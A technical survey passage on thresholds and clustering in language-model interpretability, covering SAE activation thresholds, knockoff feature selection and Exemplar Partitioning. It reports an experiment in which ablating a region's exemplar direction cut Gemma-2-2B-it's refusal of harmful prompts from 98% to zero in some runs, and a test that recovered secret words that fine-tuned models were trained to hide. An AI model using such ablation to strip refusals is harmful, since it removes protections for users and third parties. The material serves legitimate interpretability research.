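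The method assumes that the feature is common enough to make its own peak. In the invented corpus, with bins 0.01 wide, the second peak has about 50 samples per bin and the valley, at a cosine of 0.195, has about 43. A count of 43 varies by about 7 by chance, so the valley would be hard to see even with 1,000 true cases. With 120 true cases, there would be about six samples per bin and practically no valley. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the best threshold is where true and false cases are equally common, which is not quite where the total count is lowest, even when the valley is clear.

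The valley can also disappear when the scores of samples with and without the feature overlap. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* measured inner products between tokens and concept vectors. Tokens outside a concept had roughly normal scores centred on zero. Even at the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens within a concept scored above the 98th percentile of those outside it, so no threshold separates the two groups.

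One solution is to fit the threshold to each sample's highest token score. The researchers did this because most images that contained a concept had at least one token in the high tail. With one set of concept vectors, this gave an F1 of 0.83 on a dataset of everyday images, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative, and 0.45 compared with 0.35 on texts labelled for emotion. Detection was usually best when only the top 5 to 10% of the concept's tokens passed, because admitting more also let in too many tokens from other samples. This method works for finding texts that contain a feature but would be a poor way to list all the feature's tokens.

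If the task concerns individual tokens, the researcher can set a strict threshold based on the background and accept low coverage, or publish the ranking with several cutoffs. Heavy overlap is also a reason to try another layer, direction or subspace.

### The thresholds inside sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also uses a threshold to decide whether each of its latents is active. By convention, a latent is active when its output is above zero, so the rule that sets small outputs to zero acts as the threshold. Training adjusts this rule to reconstruct the model's activations accurately with few active latents, without any information about which samples have a feature.

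A ReLU SAE uses the same threshold to decide whether a latent is active and as the zero point for measuring its strength. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) rewrites a latent's output, for an activation $x$, a unit encoder direction $v$ and a threshold $t$, as $m(x \cdot v - t)$ when $x \cdot v > t$ and zero otherwise. In the paper's example, samples with and without the feature have overlapping values of $x \cdot v$. With $t = 0$, the strengths are right, but the latent is active on half of the samples without the feature. Raising $t$ to 1 removes most of these false positives but distorts the strengths for samples that have the feature.

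JumpReLU separates the two jobs. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$ and leave scores above it unchanged. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every active latent. Its average changes with the threshold as

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid s_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

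where $s_i$ is the latent's score, $p_i$ the density of its scores and $I_i$ the extra reconstruction error from switching the latent off. Training settles where, for samples exactly at the threshold, switching the latent off would add $\lambda$ to the error on average. In the simplest case, where the latent's score is the exact strength of its feature and the other latents reconstruct everything else, switching it off at score $\theta$ adds $\theta^2$, so the threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Quadrupling the penalty doubles it. A date of strength 1.5 would then count as a date at $\lambda = 1$ and not at $\lambda = 4$, although the activation is the same.

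TopK's threshold is the $k$-th highest score on each token, so a date latent with a score of 3 may be active on one token and inactive on another. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, share the budget over a batch instead, keeping the $n \times k$ highest scores among $n$ samples. In their example, some samples then have a single active latent and others more than 80. Since this makes a sample's latents depend on the rest of its batch, they replace the rule after training with a single threshold for all latents and samples:

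$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) \mid z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

The threshold is the lowest surviving score $z_{ij}$ in each batch $X$, averaged over many batches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes using this threshold as the standard way to run BatchTopK SAEs.

| SAE type | What the threshold applies to | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | One latent, on all tokens | Reconstruction error against the penalty $\lambda$ |
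| TopK | One token, for all latents | The $k$-th highest score on that token |
| BatchTopK, in training | One batch | The $n \times k$-th highest score in the batch |
| BatchTopK, after training | All latents and tokens | The average lowest surviving score |

These thresholds don't transfer between SAEs. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found much higher thresholds in BatchTopK SAEs than in JumpReLU ones. As the average number of active latents rose, the BatchTopK threshold fell but the JumpReLU thresholds rose, perhaps to offset a rise in the encoder biases.

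Classifying inactive latents can also require a threshold. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) distinguishes latents whose encoder vectors are nearly perpendicular to the activation from latents that the activation suppresses with a clearly negative score. JumpReLU thresholds provide a scale for this distinction. For other SAEs, the paper introduces an angular tolerance of 0.1, which it calls pragmatic. This tolerance equals 4.8 standard deviations of random cosines in 2,304 dimensions but only 2.8 in 768, so its strictness depends on the model's dimension.

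The SAE's threshold is a reasonable starting point. A researcher can raise it by requiring activations above some positive value, or lower it by ranking samples on their scores before the nonlinearity, and then calibrate with any of the procedures above.

### Knockoffs test latents, not samples

A search through thousands of latents for ones that predict a label will find some by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a statistical method called knockoffs to limit the false discovery rate (the expected share of selected variables that are irrelevant). Although the method ends in a threshold, it tests whether a latent carries information about a label that the other latents don't, not whether a particular sample has a feature.

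Enkhbayar used 4,096 film-review sentences with positive or negative labels and kept the 512 most active of 32,768 latents at one layer of Pythia-70M. For each latent he generated a knockoff, an artificial variable with the same correlations to the other latents but made without looking at the labels. A logistic regression with a sparsity penalty then received all 1,024 variables. The statistic for latent $j$ is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight:

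$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

An irrelevant latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents at or below $-t$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones are at or above $t$, and the method takes the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\max(1, \#\{j : W_j \geq t\})} \leq q$$

With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. The formula implies that at most 11 latents were at or below −0.158.

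Enkhbayar suggests reporting that at most 10% of the 129 selected latents are false, but the guarantee limits only the average share over repeated experiments, so the share in this selection could be higher. The guarantee also requires knowing the distribution of the latents. The knockoffs were drawn from a normal distribution, which is a doubtful model for latents that are exactly zero on most tokens. Keeping only the most active latents excluded 98% of the dictionary, including most rare features. The only accuracy given, 77.4%, is on the training data.

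It also doesn't follow that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. If two latents carry the same information, neither adds anything to the other, and the method may reject both. Knockoffs can help choose the latents for a k-sparse probe, but the researcher still needs the background estimate or labels to limit the share of false samples in the retrieved set.

### Estimating a probability instead

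A cutoff treats a sample just above the line like one far above it. The alternative is to estimate, for each score, the probability that the sample has the feature. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, do this for single neurons and latents. They collect a unit's activations on samples of each concept, estimate the density $f_i$ for concept $i$, and compute

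$$P(\text{concept } i \mid x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_m f_m(x)}$$

The formula assumes that all concepts are equally common. That may be reasonable for four kinds of news story but not for a rare feature. In the invented corpus, a sample with a cosine of 0.15 has a 96% probability of having the feature if samples with and without it are equally common, but only 21% at the true rate of 1%. At a cosine of 0.20, the probabilities are 99.9% and 94%. Retrieval therefore requires weighting each density by how common its group is.

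To remove a concept from a model, Fereidouni and colleagues multiply each activation by one minus the probability that it belongs to that concept. In 38 of 40 comparisons, this was more selective on SAE latents than on the model's own neurons. They apply it only within 2.5 standard deviations of the concept's mean, where they trust the density estimates. That limit wouldn't work for retrieving samples, because it would discard the highest scores, which are usually the best evidence that a sample has the feature.

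However, extrapolating the densities is risky. The normal curves in the invented example have different widths, so at a cosine of −0.6 they give a probability near 100% that the feature is present. A researcher can prevent this by requiring the probability to rise with the score. Probabilities also have to be checked on new data. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes' probabilities matched the labels better on some datasets than on others, and that the probes mostly underestimated the stakes.

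Someone who needs a list still has to choose a cutoff, but a probability is easier to choose than a cosine. The rule from the start of this section is to retrieve a sample when its probability is at least $c_F/(c_F + c_M)$. The same cutoff works for common and rare features, even though their cosine thresholds differ.

### What to report

A reader can't interpret "cosine above 0.15" without knowing what went into the cosine. A sufficient report for the invented corpus might look like this:

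| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Layer 18, first tokens dropped, mean of a broad corpus subtracted |
| Direction | Difference of means, from 200 dates and 2,000 other tokens |
| Threshold | 0.15, from held-out labels with equal costs |
| Set size | 1,028 of 100,000 tokens |
| Neighbouring thresholds | 3,222 tokens at 0.10; 737 at 0.20 |
| Checked just above the line | 25 true of 90 between 0.15 and 0.16 |
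| Checked just below the line | 21 true of 140 between 0.14 and 0.15 |

Sweeping the threshold shows whether a conclusion depends on the exact number. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a good example, although it filters latents rather than samples. It uses a cut of 0.5, a round number fixed in advance, and then varies it. Between 0.35 and 0.70, precision ranges from 0.35 to 0.64 and coverage from 0.29 to 0.71, without a jump at 0.5. A cut of 0.60 gives better precision than 0.5 but finds only 41% of the 17 interpretable latents. Below about 0.25 the filter barely helps, because the latents it keeps are at most 1.15 times as likely to be interpretable as those in the unfiltered set. Above 0.75 fewer than six latents remain, too few for reliable estimates.

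Hand checks should focus on samples near the threshold, because a small change in the threshold would reclassify them. In the example, 87% of the retrieved tokens have the feature, but only 28% of those with similarities between 0.15 and 0.16 do. Checking only the highest-scoring tokens would miss this. The checker should judge samples from both sides of the threshold in random order, without seeing their scores, since knowing that a token passed makes the checker more likely to see a date in it.

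## Grouping activations without a given feature

Without a feature direction, a researcher can still compare activations with each other, group similar ones, and look for what each group has in common. A cosine threshold alone doesn't determine the groups, because activation A may be similar to B, and B to C, while A and C are barely similar. The researcher also needs a rule for turning pairwise similarities into groups.

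### From pairs to groups

Take three vectors in a plane, with A at 0 degrees, B at 40 and C at 80. The cosine is 0.77 between A and B and between B and C, but only 0.17 between A and C. At a threshold of 0.7, A–B and B–C pass and A–C fails. Three common rules then give different groups:

- Single linkage connects every pair that passes and treats everything connected, even indirectly, as one group. It puts A, B and C together.
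- Complete linkage requires every pair within a group to pass. It gives either {A, B} and {C} or {A} and {B, C}, and the similarities offer no reason to prefer one over the other.
- Leader clustering takes the vectors one at a time. The first becomes the leader of a group, and each later vector joins the nearest leader if the two pass the threshold, or otherwise becomes a new leader. If A comes first and B second, B joins A and C starts its own group. If B comes first, A and C both join it.

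Single linkage suits features that form a curve. When the days of the week lie on a circle, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62 in the plane of the circle. Single linkage with a threshold of 0.6 therefore puts all seven days in one group, although Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90. Leader clustering at the same threshold, given the days in order from Monday, makes three groups: Sunday to Tuesday, Wednesday with Thursday, and Friday with Saturday.

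The same chaining can merge different features. In the earlier example, the Christmas and December directions had a cosine of 0.5, and a text with both features had a cosine of 0.87 with each. At a threshold of 0.7, one such text links a purely Christmas text to a purely December one, and a large corpus contains many such texts.

In leader clustering, every member of a group has a cosine of at least $\tau$ with the leader, so any two members have a cosine of at least $2\tau^2 - 1$ with each other. This is a weak guarantee. For $\tau = 0.7$ the limit is −0.02, so two perpendicular activations can share a group. If the members have nothing in common except their similarity to the leader, those at the edge of the group have a cosine of about $\tau^2$ with each other, which is 0.49 for the same $\tau$.

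Leader clustering also takes much less compute because it compares each activation only with the leaders. For 3.6 million activations and 5,796 leaders, that is at most 21 billion comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 6.6 trillion.

### How Exemplar Partitioning works

Rumbelow's method, Exemplar Partitioning, is leader clustering with a threshold calculated from the data. She calls the leaders exemplars and the groups regions. The procedure has four steps:

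1. Calculate a centre $\mu$ from a calibration sample. Rumbelow scales each activation to unit length, averages the results and rescales the average to unit length. She then multiplies this direction by the mean inner product of the original activations with it. To remove the component that activations share, she replaces every activation $a$ with $\phi(a) = (a - \mu)/\|a - \mu\|$.
2. Choose a percentile $p$ and convert it into a threshold. Within each calibration batch, find the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) that $p$% of pairs fall below. The average over batches is the threshold $\theta_p$.
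3. Run leader clustering on a stream of activations from a corpus, with $\theta_p$ as the greatest distance at which an activation can join a region.
4. Stop when a full batch produces no new exemplars. In the dictionaries built from the Pile, a large public text corpus, a batch has 128 sequences of 128 tokens, or 16,384 activations.

Each group's centre is a fixed exemplar. Rumbelow tried using the group's running mean instead, but the centres often drifted towards the overall mean, and some groups absorbed most of the activations. She still stores each group's mean and uses it later as a direction.

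The stored mean can include activations that no longer belong to the region. Suppose B is at 44 degrees instead of 40, and the vectors arrive in the order A, B, C. B's cosine similarity with A exceeds the threshold of 0.7, so B joins A's region. C then becomes an exemplar, 36 degrees from B. If B arrived now, it would join C's region, but A's stored mean still includes B.

The stopping rule leaves some uncertainty about coverage. If a share $q$ of activations lay outside every region, a batch of 16,384 independent activations would contain none of them with probability $(1-q)^{16384}$. This is 5% when $q$ is about 0.018%, or one activation in 5,500. The true share could be higher, because tokens from the same text aren't independent and the procedure can stop by chance at any batch. Rumbelow has not measured how much larger the dictionaries would be with a stricter rule.

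Building a coarse dictionary also stops after fewer tokens. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, the build with $p = 8$ used about 295,000 tokens and the one with $p = 1$ used 3.6 million. A feature present on one token in 100,000 would occur about three times in the first stream and 36 times in the second. Even the larger build used about 1,100 times fewer tokens than training a comparable SAE.

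### What a percentile makes comparable

With the same $p$, about the same share of activation pairs pass the threshold in every layer and model. The angle, the number of regions and the meaning of the regions can all differ. An earlier version of Rumbelow's paper gives these values for $p = 10$:

| Model | Layer | Threshold as a cosine | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 0.126 | 203 |
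| Gemma-2-2B-it | 12 | 0.115 | 145 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 0.093 | 192 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 20 | 0.088 | 176 |

These thresholds are very low. An activation with a cosine of 0.126 to its exemplar is 83 degrees away from it, and only 1.6% of its squared length lies along the exemplar's direction. For random directions in 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.126 would be six standard deviations above zero, but a tenth of real pairs exceed it.

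The choice of texts can change the threshold more than the choice of layer. On 600 harmful and harmless instructions, with $p = 12$ at layer 20, the cosine threshold was 0.16 in the base model and 0.35 in the instruction-tuned one. The base model's dictionary had 77 regions, and the instruction-tuned model's had 207.

The same percentile can group samples differently in different layers. Suppose the cosines of random pairs are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in one layer and 0.10 in another. With $p = 1$, the thresholds are 0.116 and 0.233. If two samples each have five features and share one of them, and all the features are equally strong and perpendicular, their cosine is 0.2. This is above the threshold in the first layer but below it in the second, even though the samples share one feature in both.

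Dictionaries of about the same size can split the same kind of prompt into different numbers of regions. Rumbelow built dictionaries with $p = 12$ from 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts, using the last token of each. At the layers that best separated the two kinds, Gemma-2-2B-it had 162 regions and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 161. Almost all harmful prompts were in regions that contained no harmless ones, but Gemma had 37 such regions and Llama had 91. On average, each of these regions held 2.7% of the harmful prompts in Gemma and 1.1% in Llama. A researcher who retrieved only one of them would therefore get no harmless prompts but would miss nearly all the harmful ones.

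Comparing how many regions different kinds of text need requires keeping the absolute distance the same. Rumbelow compared chat, mathematics and code using one threshold from the Pile at each layer. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, chat needed 89 regions, mathematics 54 and code 42. These counts are harder to compare across layers because each layer has its own threshold.

### Detecting named concepts with regions

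In Rumbelow's AxBench test, mentioned earlier, each of the 500 concepts comes with 144 training texts, half of them positive, and 72 test texts. A text's score is that of its highest-scoring token. For each concept, she chose the region with the highest AUROC on the training texts and measured that region's AUROC on the test texts. The results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it were:

| $p$ | Regions | AUROC, region means | AUROC, exemplars |
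|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |

As resolution increases, the exemplar scores fall from 0.866 at 226 regions to 0.832 at 5,796, then rise to 0.914. Each resolution has only one build, with one order of the data, so part of this pattern may come from which activations happened to become exemplars.

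The advantage of means over exemplars may also depend on how the researcher chooses the regions. In the earlier version of her paper, Rumbelow chose the region with the largest difference in mean cosine between positive and negative texts. With $p = 1$ and the same number of regions, exemplars scored 0.881 and means 0.864 in that version, the reverse of the current ranking.

Methods that use the labels differently provide a comparison:

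| Method | Use of the labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | Train an intervention for each concept | 0.965 |
| Difference of means | Fit a direction for each concept | 0.946 |
| Linear probe | Fit a direction for each concept | 0.946 |
| Region means, $p = 1$ | Choose one of 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | Fit a classifier to the words | 0.931 |
| Prompted model | None; it receives the concept's description | 0.921 |
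| Best SAE latent | Choose one of 16,384 latents | 0.911 |
| Paired SAE latent | None; the benchmark supplies the latent | 0.755 |

The fairest comparison for region means is with the best SAE latent, because both methods build a dictionary without labels and then use labels to choose from it. Region means scored 0.026 higher, but the two dictionaries came from different text. An SAE latent also gives zero to every text on which it is inactive, so unlike cosine similarity, it can't rank those texts, which may account for some of the gap.

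The separate test set is essential. With 72 positive and 72 negative texts, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard deviation of about 0.048, so the best of 5,796 independent useless scores would reach about 0.68 on the training texts by chance, but only about 0.5 on the test texts.

Once the dictionary is built, this test does not use region membership. The score is the cosine with an exemplar or a mean, and tokens from any region can contribute. The results show that clustering finds useful feature directions, but the members of a region could still be a poor list of the samples with the concept.

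AxBench also names its concepts in advance, but the main reason to group activations without a direction is to find features nobody thought to look for. Rumbelow tested this on 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. She built a dictionary for each version from two fixed tokens at the start of its replies and looked for regions that contained none of the original model's activations. She then ranked the vocabulary by cosine similarity with each region's mean. In 17 of the 21, the secret word was among the top four tokens for at least one of these regions.

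Rumbelow knew the secret word when picking the best region for each version, which makes the result look stronger than it is. An automatic rule that checked only the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the trained version found the word in 13 of the 21.

### Regions follow the strongest features

When two activations are compared as wholes, their strongest features have the most influence on the result. Rumbelow gives the example of a colour word whose activation has a strong colour feature, a weaker one for the language of the sentence, and a still weaker one for grammatical role. Suppose these have strengths of 3, 2 and 1 and perpendicular directions, so that the squared length is 14. The cosine between two such words is then the sum of the squared strengths of the features they share, divided by 14:

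| Shared features | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Colour, language | 0.93 |
| Colour, role | 0.71 |
| Colour | 0.64 |
| Language, role | 0.36 |
| Language | 0.29 |
| Role | 0.07 |

A threshold of 0.6 groups the words by colour, and a threshold of 0.8 groups them by both colour and language, which gives 50 groups for ten colours and five languages. No threshold groups them by language alone, because any threshold low enough to match two French words of different colours also matches red words in different languages. To find all the French words, the researcher has to merge the ten French groups or first project the activations onto a subspace without the colour feature.

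Rumbelow observed this behaviour in a small experiment with prompts such as "40 (blue) red", which combine a background colour in brackets with a final colour. With a coarse threshold, 300 prompts formed three regions, one for each final colour, and with a finer threshold they formed six, one for each ordered pair of colours. The method didn't produce a region for a background colour alone.

This makes descriptions of groups less informative than they look. If every member of a region is a French word for red, a language model's description of the region may include only the colour, because that is the most obvious thing they share. Rumbelow suggests comparing each region with its neighbours to identify the weaker features, but hasn't tested this.

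### Overlap with SAE latents

Regions and SAE latents mostly pick out different tokens. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Rumbelow took the tokens with the highest cosine similarity to each region's representative (its exemplar or mean) and the tokens on which each latent was most active, up to 100 in each case. She measured overlap with F1, which for two lists of 100 is the share of tokens they have in common.

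Counting an overlap above 0.5 as a match, about 20% of the 203 region means matched some latent with $p = 10$. Only 39 of 13,959 latents matched a region mean, which is expected because 203 regions can't match many latents. With $p = 1$ and 20,295 regions, 1,091 of 16,338 latents (6.7%) had a match, but the share of regions with a match fell to 11%.

These comparisons use only the highest-scoring tokens in a sample of 300,000 to 500,000, so they leave out tokens that just pass a threshold. Rumbelow notes that low overlap doesn't show that either method misses concepts the other finds.

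### How much a one-region code keeps

Exemplar Partitioning replaces each token's activation, a vector with 2,304 coordinates, with the number of its region. With 203 regions, this number contains at most 7.7 bits of information. To measure the loss, Rumbelow trained linear probes on the share of each text's tokens in each region and compared them with probes trained on the text's average activation.

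| Probe | Regions, $p = 10$ | Activations | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | 0.641 | 0.652 | 98% |
| All coordinates | 0.786 | 0.959 | 82% |

The earlier version of Rumbelow's paper gave the first figure as 97% in its abstract and 98% in the text. The baseline is weak, since there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to represent a feature. The earlier version also reported an accuracy of about 0.73 for the best single latent in trained SAEs.

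With all coordinates, finer dictionaries keep more of the accuracy, up to 90.5% at $p = 1$. But these percentages include the accuracy that guessing would achieve. If half the texts in each task are positive, guessing has an accuracy of 0.5, and the region code keeps 62% of the improvement over guessing at $p = 10$ and about 80% at $p = 1$.

### Dependence on the order of the data

The groups in the three-vector example depended on which vector came first, and the same happens with real activations. At each of three resolutions, Rumbelow built five dictionaries by processing the same data in different orders. For every two dictionaries, she paired their regions to maximize the total cosine similarity between the paired regions' means. A region's stability is the average cosine similarity between its mean and those of its partners in the other dictionaries.

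Stability can be predicted from a single dictionary. For a region with $n$ members, Rumbelow calculates

$$D = \log_{10}(n c^2), \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\Big\|\sum_{a} \phi(a)\Big\|$$

where the sum runs over the members. The coherence $c$ is 1 if all members point in the same direction. Its square equals the average cosine over all pairs of members, counting each member's cosine of 1 with itself. If the members have nothing in common, $c^2$ is about $1/n$ and $D$ is about zero, the same as for a region with a single member. A region with 50 members and a coherence of 0.9 has a $D$ of 1.6, while one with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.3 has a $D$ of 1.95.

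The rank correlation between $D$ and stability was 0.67 to 0.69. The fifth of regions with the highest $D$ had an average stability of 0.80 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the lowest fifth. Most of this correlation comes from region size, since the number of members alone had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65 with stability. Keeping only regions with a high $D$ therefore mostly keeps large ones, which could remove the regions of rare features. SAEs also change with the random seed, but $D$ identifies the less reliable regions without a second build.

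Even a region that looks good may have a badly placed exemplar. In the earlier version of the paper, Rumbelow grouped activations from harmful and harmless prompts and found the region where Gemma-2-2B-it most often refused to answer. She then removed the direction of that region's exemplar from the model's activations. She tried four orders of the data at each of three resolutions, and two of the four lowered the refusal rate on new harmful prompts by at least 50 percentage points. The largest drop was from 98% to zero, while other orders had no effect.

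The regions that failed were smaller and purer. The model refused at least 98% of the prompts in them, compared with 66 to 83% in the regions that worked. Rumbelow's explanation is that an exemplar at the edge of a cluster captures only part of it, whereas one near the centre also includes borderline cases. Choosing the purest region would therefore have produced the worse direction.

### Fixing the number of groups or requiring density

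K-means clustering fixes the number of groups, $k$, instead of the threshold. The researcher chooses $k$ starting centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. For the vectors A, B and C, $k = 1$ puts all three together and $k = 3$ separates them. With $k = 2$, B can be grouped with A or C, depending on the starting centres.

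K-means favours common content over rare features. Suppose it minimises the sum, over all samples, of one minus the cosine between each sample and its centre. If ten samples of a rare feature are perpendicular to the nearest centre, giving them their own centre would reduce this sum by at most 10. Using that centre to split a group of 10,000 samples instead would reduce the sum more if it raised their average cosine by more than 0.001. Leader clustering starts a new group whenever a sample falls outside the threshold of every existing leader, whether that sample contains a rare feature or is a meaningless outlier.

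Density clustering forms groups only where vectors are crowded. In the basic version, a vector is a core vector if at least $m$ vectors, including itself, have a similarity to it of at least a chosen threshold. Core vectors that meet the threshold with each other share a group, other vectors join the group of a core vector they are similar enough to, and the rest are noise. With a threshold of 0.7, B is a core vector and A and C join its group if $m = 3$, but all three are noise if $m = 4$. HDBSCAN, a hierarchical version, forms groups at all thresholds and keeps those that persist over a wide range of them.

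Researchers can also group latents instead of samples by applying density clustering to an SAE's decoder vectors. Because the method links neighbouring vectors, it could join the latents for the seven days of the week into one group even when those for Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions. Researchers can then retrieve every sample on which any latent in the group is active, or project activations onto the span of the group's decoder vectors. But clustering by decoder similarity doesn't always find such groups, and it failed to find the one for days of the week in tests by Bhalla and colleagues.

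Density clustering may label many latents as noise, because directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be far apart. A latent labelled as noise can still represent a feature well, since the label means only that the dictionary has no similar latents to group it with.

### Nearest group or close enough

Once the groups exist, the researcher needs a rule for assigning new samples. K-means assigns every sample to its nearest centre, however far away. Exemplar Partitioning uses the threshold while building the dictionary, but afterwards it also assigns every activation to the nearest exemplar. Suppose A at 0 degrees and C at 80 degrees are exemplars and the threshold is 0.7:

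| New activation | Cosine with A | Cosine with C | Nearest exemplar | Nearest, if within the threshold | All within the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.34 | A | A | A |
| 38° | 0.79 | 0.74 | A | A | A and C |
| 140° | −0.77 | 0.50 | C | None | None |

Forced assignment puts the activation at 140 degrees in C's region even though it fails the threshold, and leaves out the activation at 38 degrees even though it passes. Listing all exemplars within the threshold for each activation avoids both problems. Each exemplar then works like a feature direction with a cosine threshold.

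The difference can be large in a fine dictionary. With $p = 1$, about 1% of activations would be within the threshold of a typical activation, but the average region in a dictionary with 5,796 regions contains only 0.017% of activations, because the rest fall in neighbouring regions. Exemplars probably have fewer activations within the threshold than a typical activation does, since each had to be far from all earlier exemplars, but most region boundaries still depend more on the neighbouring exemplars than on the threshold. Adding an exemplar can therefore remove samples from a region even though their similarity to that region's exemplar hasn't changed.

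The distance to the nearest exemplar also gives some indication of whether a sample resembles the data used to build the dictionary. Rumbelow measured this distance for 20,000 held-out activations from each of several sources. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, activations from random tokens were on average 0.04 to 0.08 farther from their nearest exemplar than activations from the Pile. An average gap doesn't show how many unfamiliar samples a threshold would reject, so the researcher has to calibrate the threshold using the distances for held-out activations from familiar text.

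## Coverage and interpretability at different thresholds

Raising a threshold usually makes a group of samples easier to describe, because the samples that remain have more in common. It also excludes samples that do have the feature, sometimes every sample of one kind, such as all the relative dates in the first example. Most experiments on this trade-off vary how strongly an SAE latent must be active rather than a cosine threshold, and the two kinds of threshold can select different samples.

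### Activation strength and cosine similarity

A latent's strength is an inner product, so it grows with the length of the activation vector. With a unit encoder vector and no bias, an activation of length 100 reaches a strength of 15 at a cosine of 0.15, while one of length 40 needs a cosine of 0.375. A strength threshold is equivalent to a cosine threshold on the encoder vector only if all centred activations have the same length. When lengths vary, a finding such as "stricter selection gives clearer groups" may still hold for cosine, but the threshold value and the list of selected samples don't carry over.

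Activation strength also has no common scale across models. For example, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested only latents whose highest activation exceeded a minimum of 0.1 for Pythia-160M and 100 for Apertus-8B.

### RouteSAE's threshold sweep

Shi and colleagues varied a threshold on activation strength for RouteSAE, an SAE that covers several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each input, a small network called a router chooses one of layers 3 to 11 and passes that layer's activation to a shared SAE with 16,384 latents.

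Shi and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through the model and saved a context (a token with its surrounding text) for a latent only if the latent's strength exceeded the threshold. They kept the two strongest contexts for each distinct token and dropped latents with fewer than four contexts in total. GPT-4o then rated a random sample of 100 remaining latents from each SAE on a scale of 1 to 5.

As the threshold rose, the number of surviving latents fell and their average rating increased, whatever number of latents the SAE allowed to be active per token. Shi and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 as a balance between quantity and quality, and used it to compare RouteSAE with other designs:

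| SAE | Latents kept at 15 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and Gated | Over 1,000 each | Lowest of all |
| TopK | Over 3,000 | Over 4.0 with 48 active latents, about 3.7 with 72 |
| Crosscoder | About 200 | About 3.9 |
| RouteSAE | Over 4,000 | Above 4.4 |

A crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for every layer and sums the encoders' outputs. Shi and colleagues warn that its best threshold is probably lower than 15, so the count of 200 may not reflect how many good latents it has. They also wrote their own implementation because no official code existed.

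The same caution applies to RouteSAE, which multiplies each activation by the router's probability for the chosen layer before encoding it. Ignoring the offset, a token with a router probability of 0.5 needs an activation twice as strong as it would without this scaling to reach the threshold of 15. A fairer comparison would keep the same number of latents from each SAE and compare their ratings, or compare how many latents each SAE keeps at the same rating.

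The rise in ratings has two possible causes. Latents that never exceed the threshold drop out, and those that remain are represented only by their strongest contexts. Rating the same latents at every threshold would separate the two causes.

The rating also only measures whether the contexts fit together. GPT-4o gives a 5 for a clear pattern with no deviating examples, but it isn't shown texts on which the latent is inactive, and it doesn't have to predict anything. One latent, described as the day of the month in dates, received a 5. Shi and colleagues print three of its contexts, with strengths of 22.78 for "January 1", 20.76 for "March 19, 2003" and 15.03 for "1 January 2007". In the third, the active token is the month. A threshold of 16 would remove this context, so the description would fit the remaining ones better, but the researcher would no longer see that the latent also responds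 to months.

Even strong, consistent contexts can get a poor description. GPT-4o described another latent as "enumeration or distribution" and cited words such as "each" and "both", but the three printed contexts are all about moving on to a next topic or task. The latent must have had at least one more context to be included, which may have fitted the description better.

### What weak activations contain

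Anthropic's early work on SAEs compared strong and weak activations. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script in a one-layer model. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Arabic's share was 25% where the latent was barely active and 98% where its strength exceeded 5. In 2024, Anthropic researchers had a language model rate how well texts matched the descriptions of several latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the match was again better at higher strengths. Robert Huben, who commented on that work, found the long tail of weak activations often uninterpretable.

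One reading is that weak activations are mostly noise from interference, so a stricter threshold removes errors and loses little.

Weak activations may instead carry meaning that the description leaves out. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that descriptions written from the strongest examples are often concise and accurate for those examples but fail to capture the rest. Weak examples can therefore look like noise to a judge who compares them with such a description, even when they share a broader property.

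Three quarters of the Arabic latent's weakest activations were on non-Arabic text, so they would be a poor way to list Arabic tokens. But Arabic was still about 190 times as common among them as in the training data (25% compared with 0.13%), so even a weak activation greatly raised the probability that the text was Arabic.

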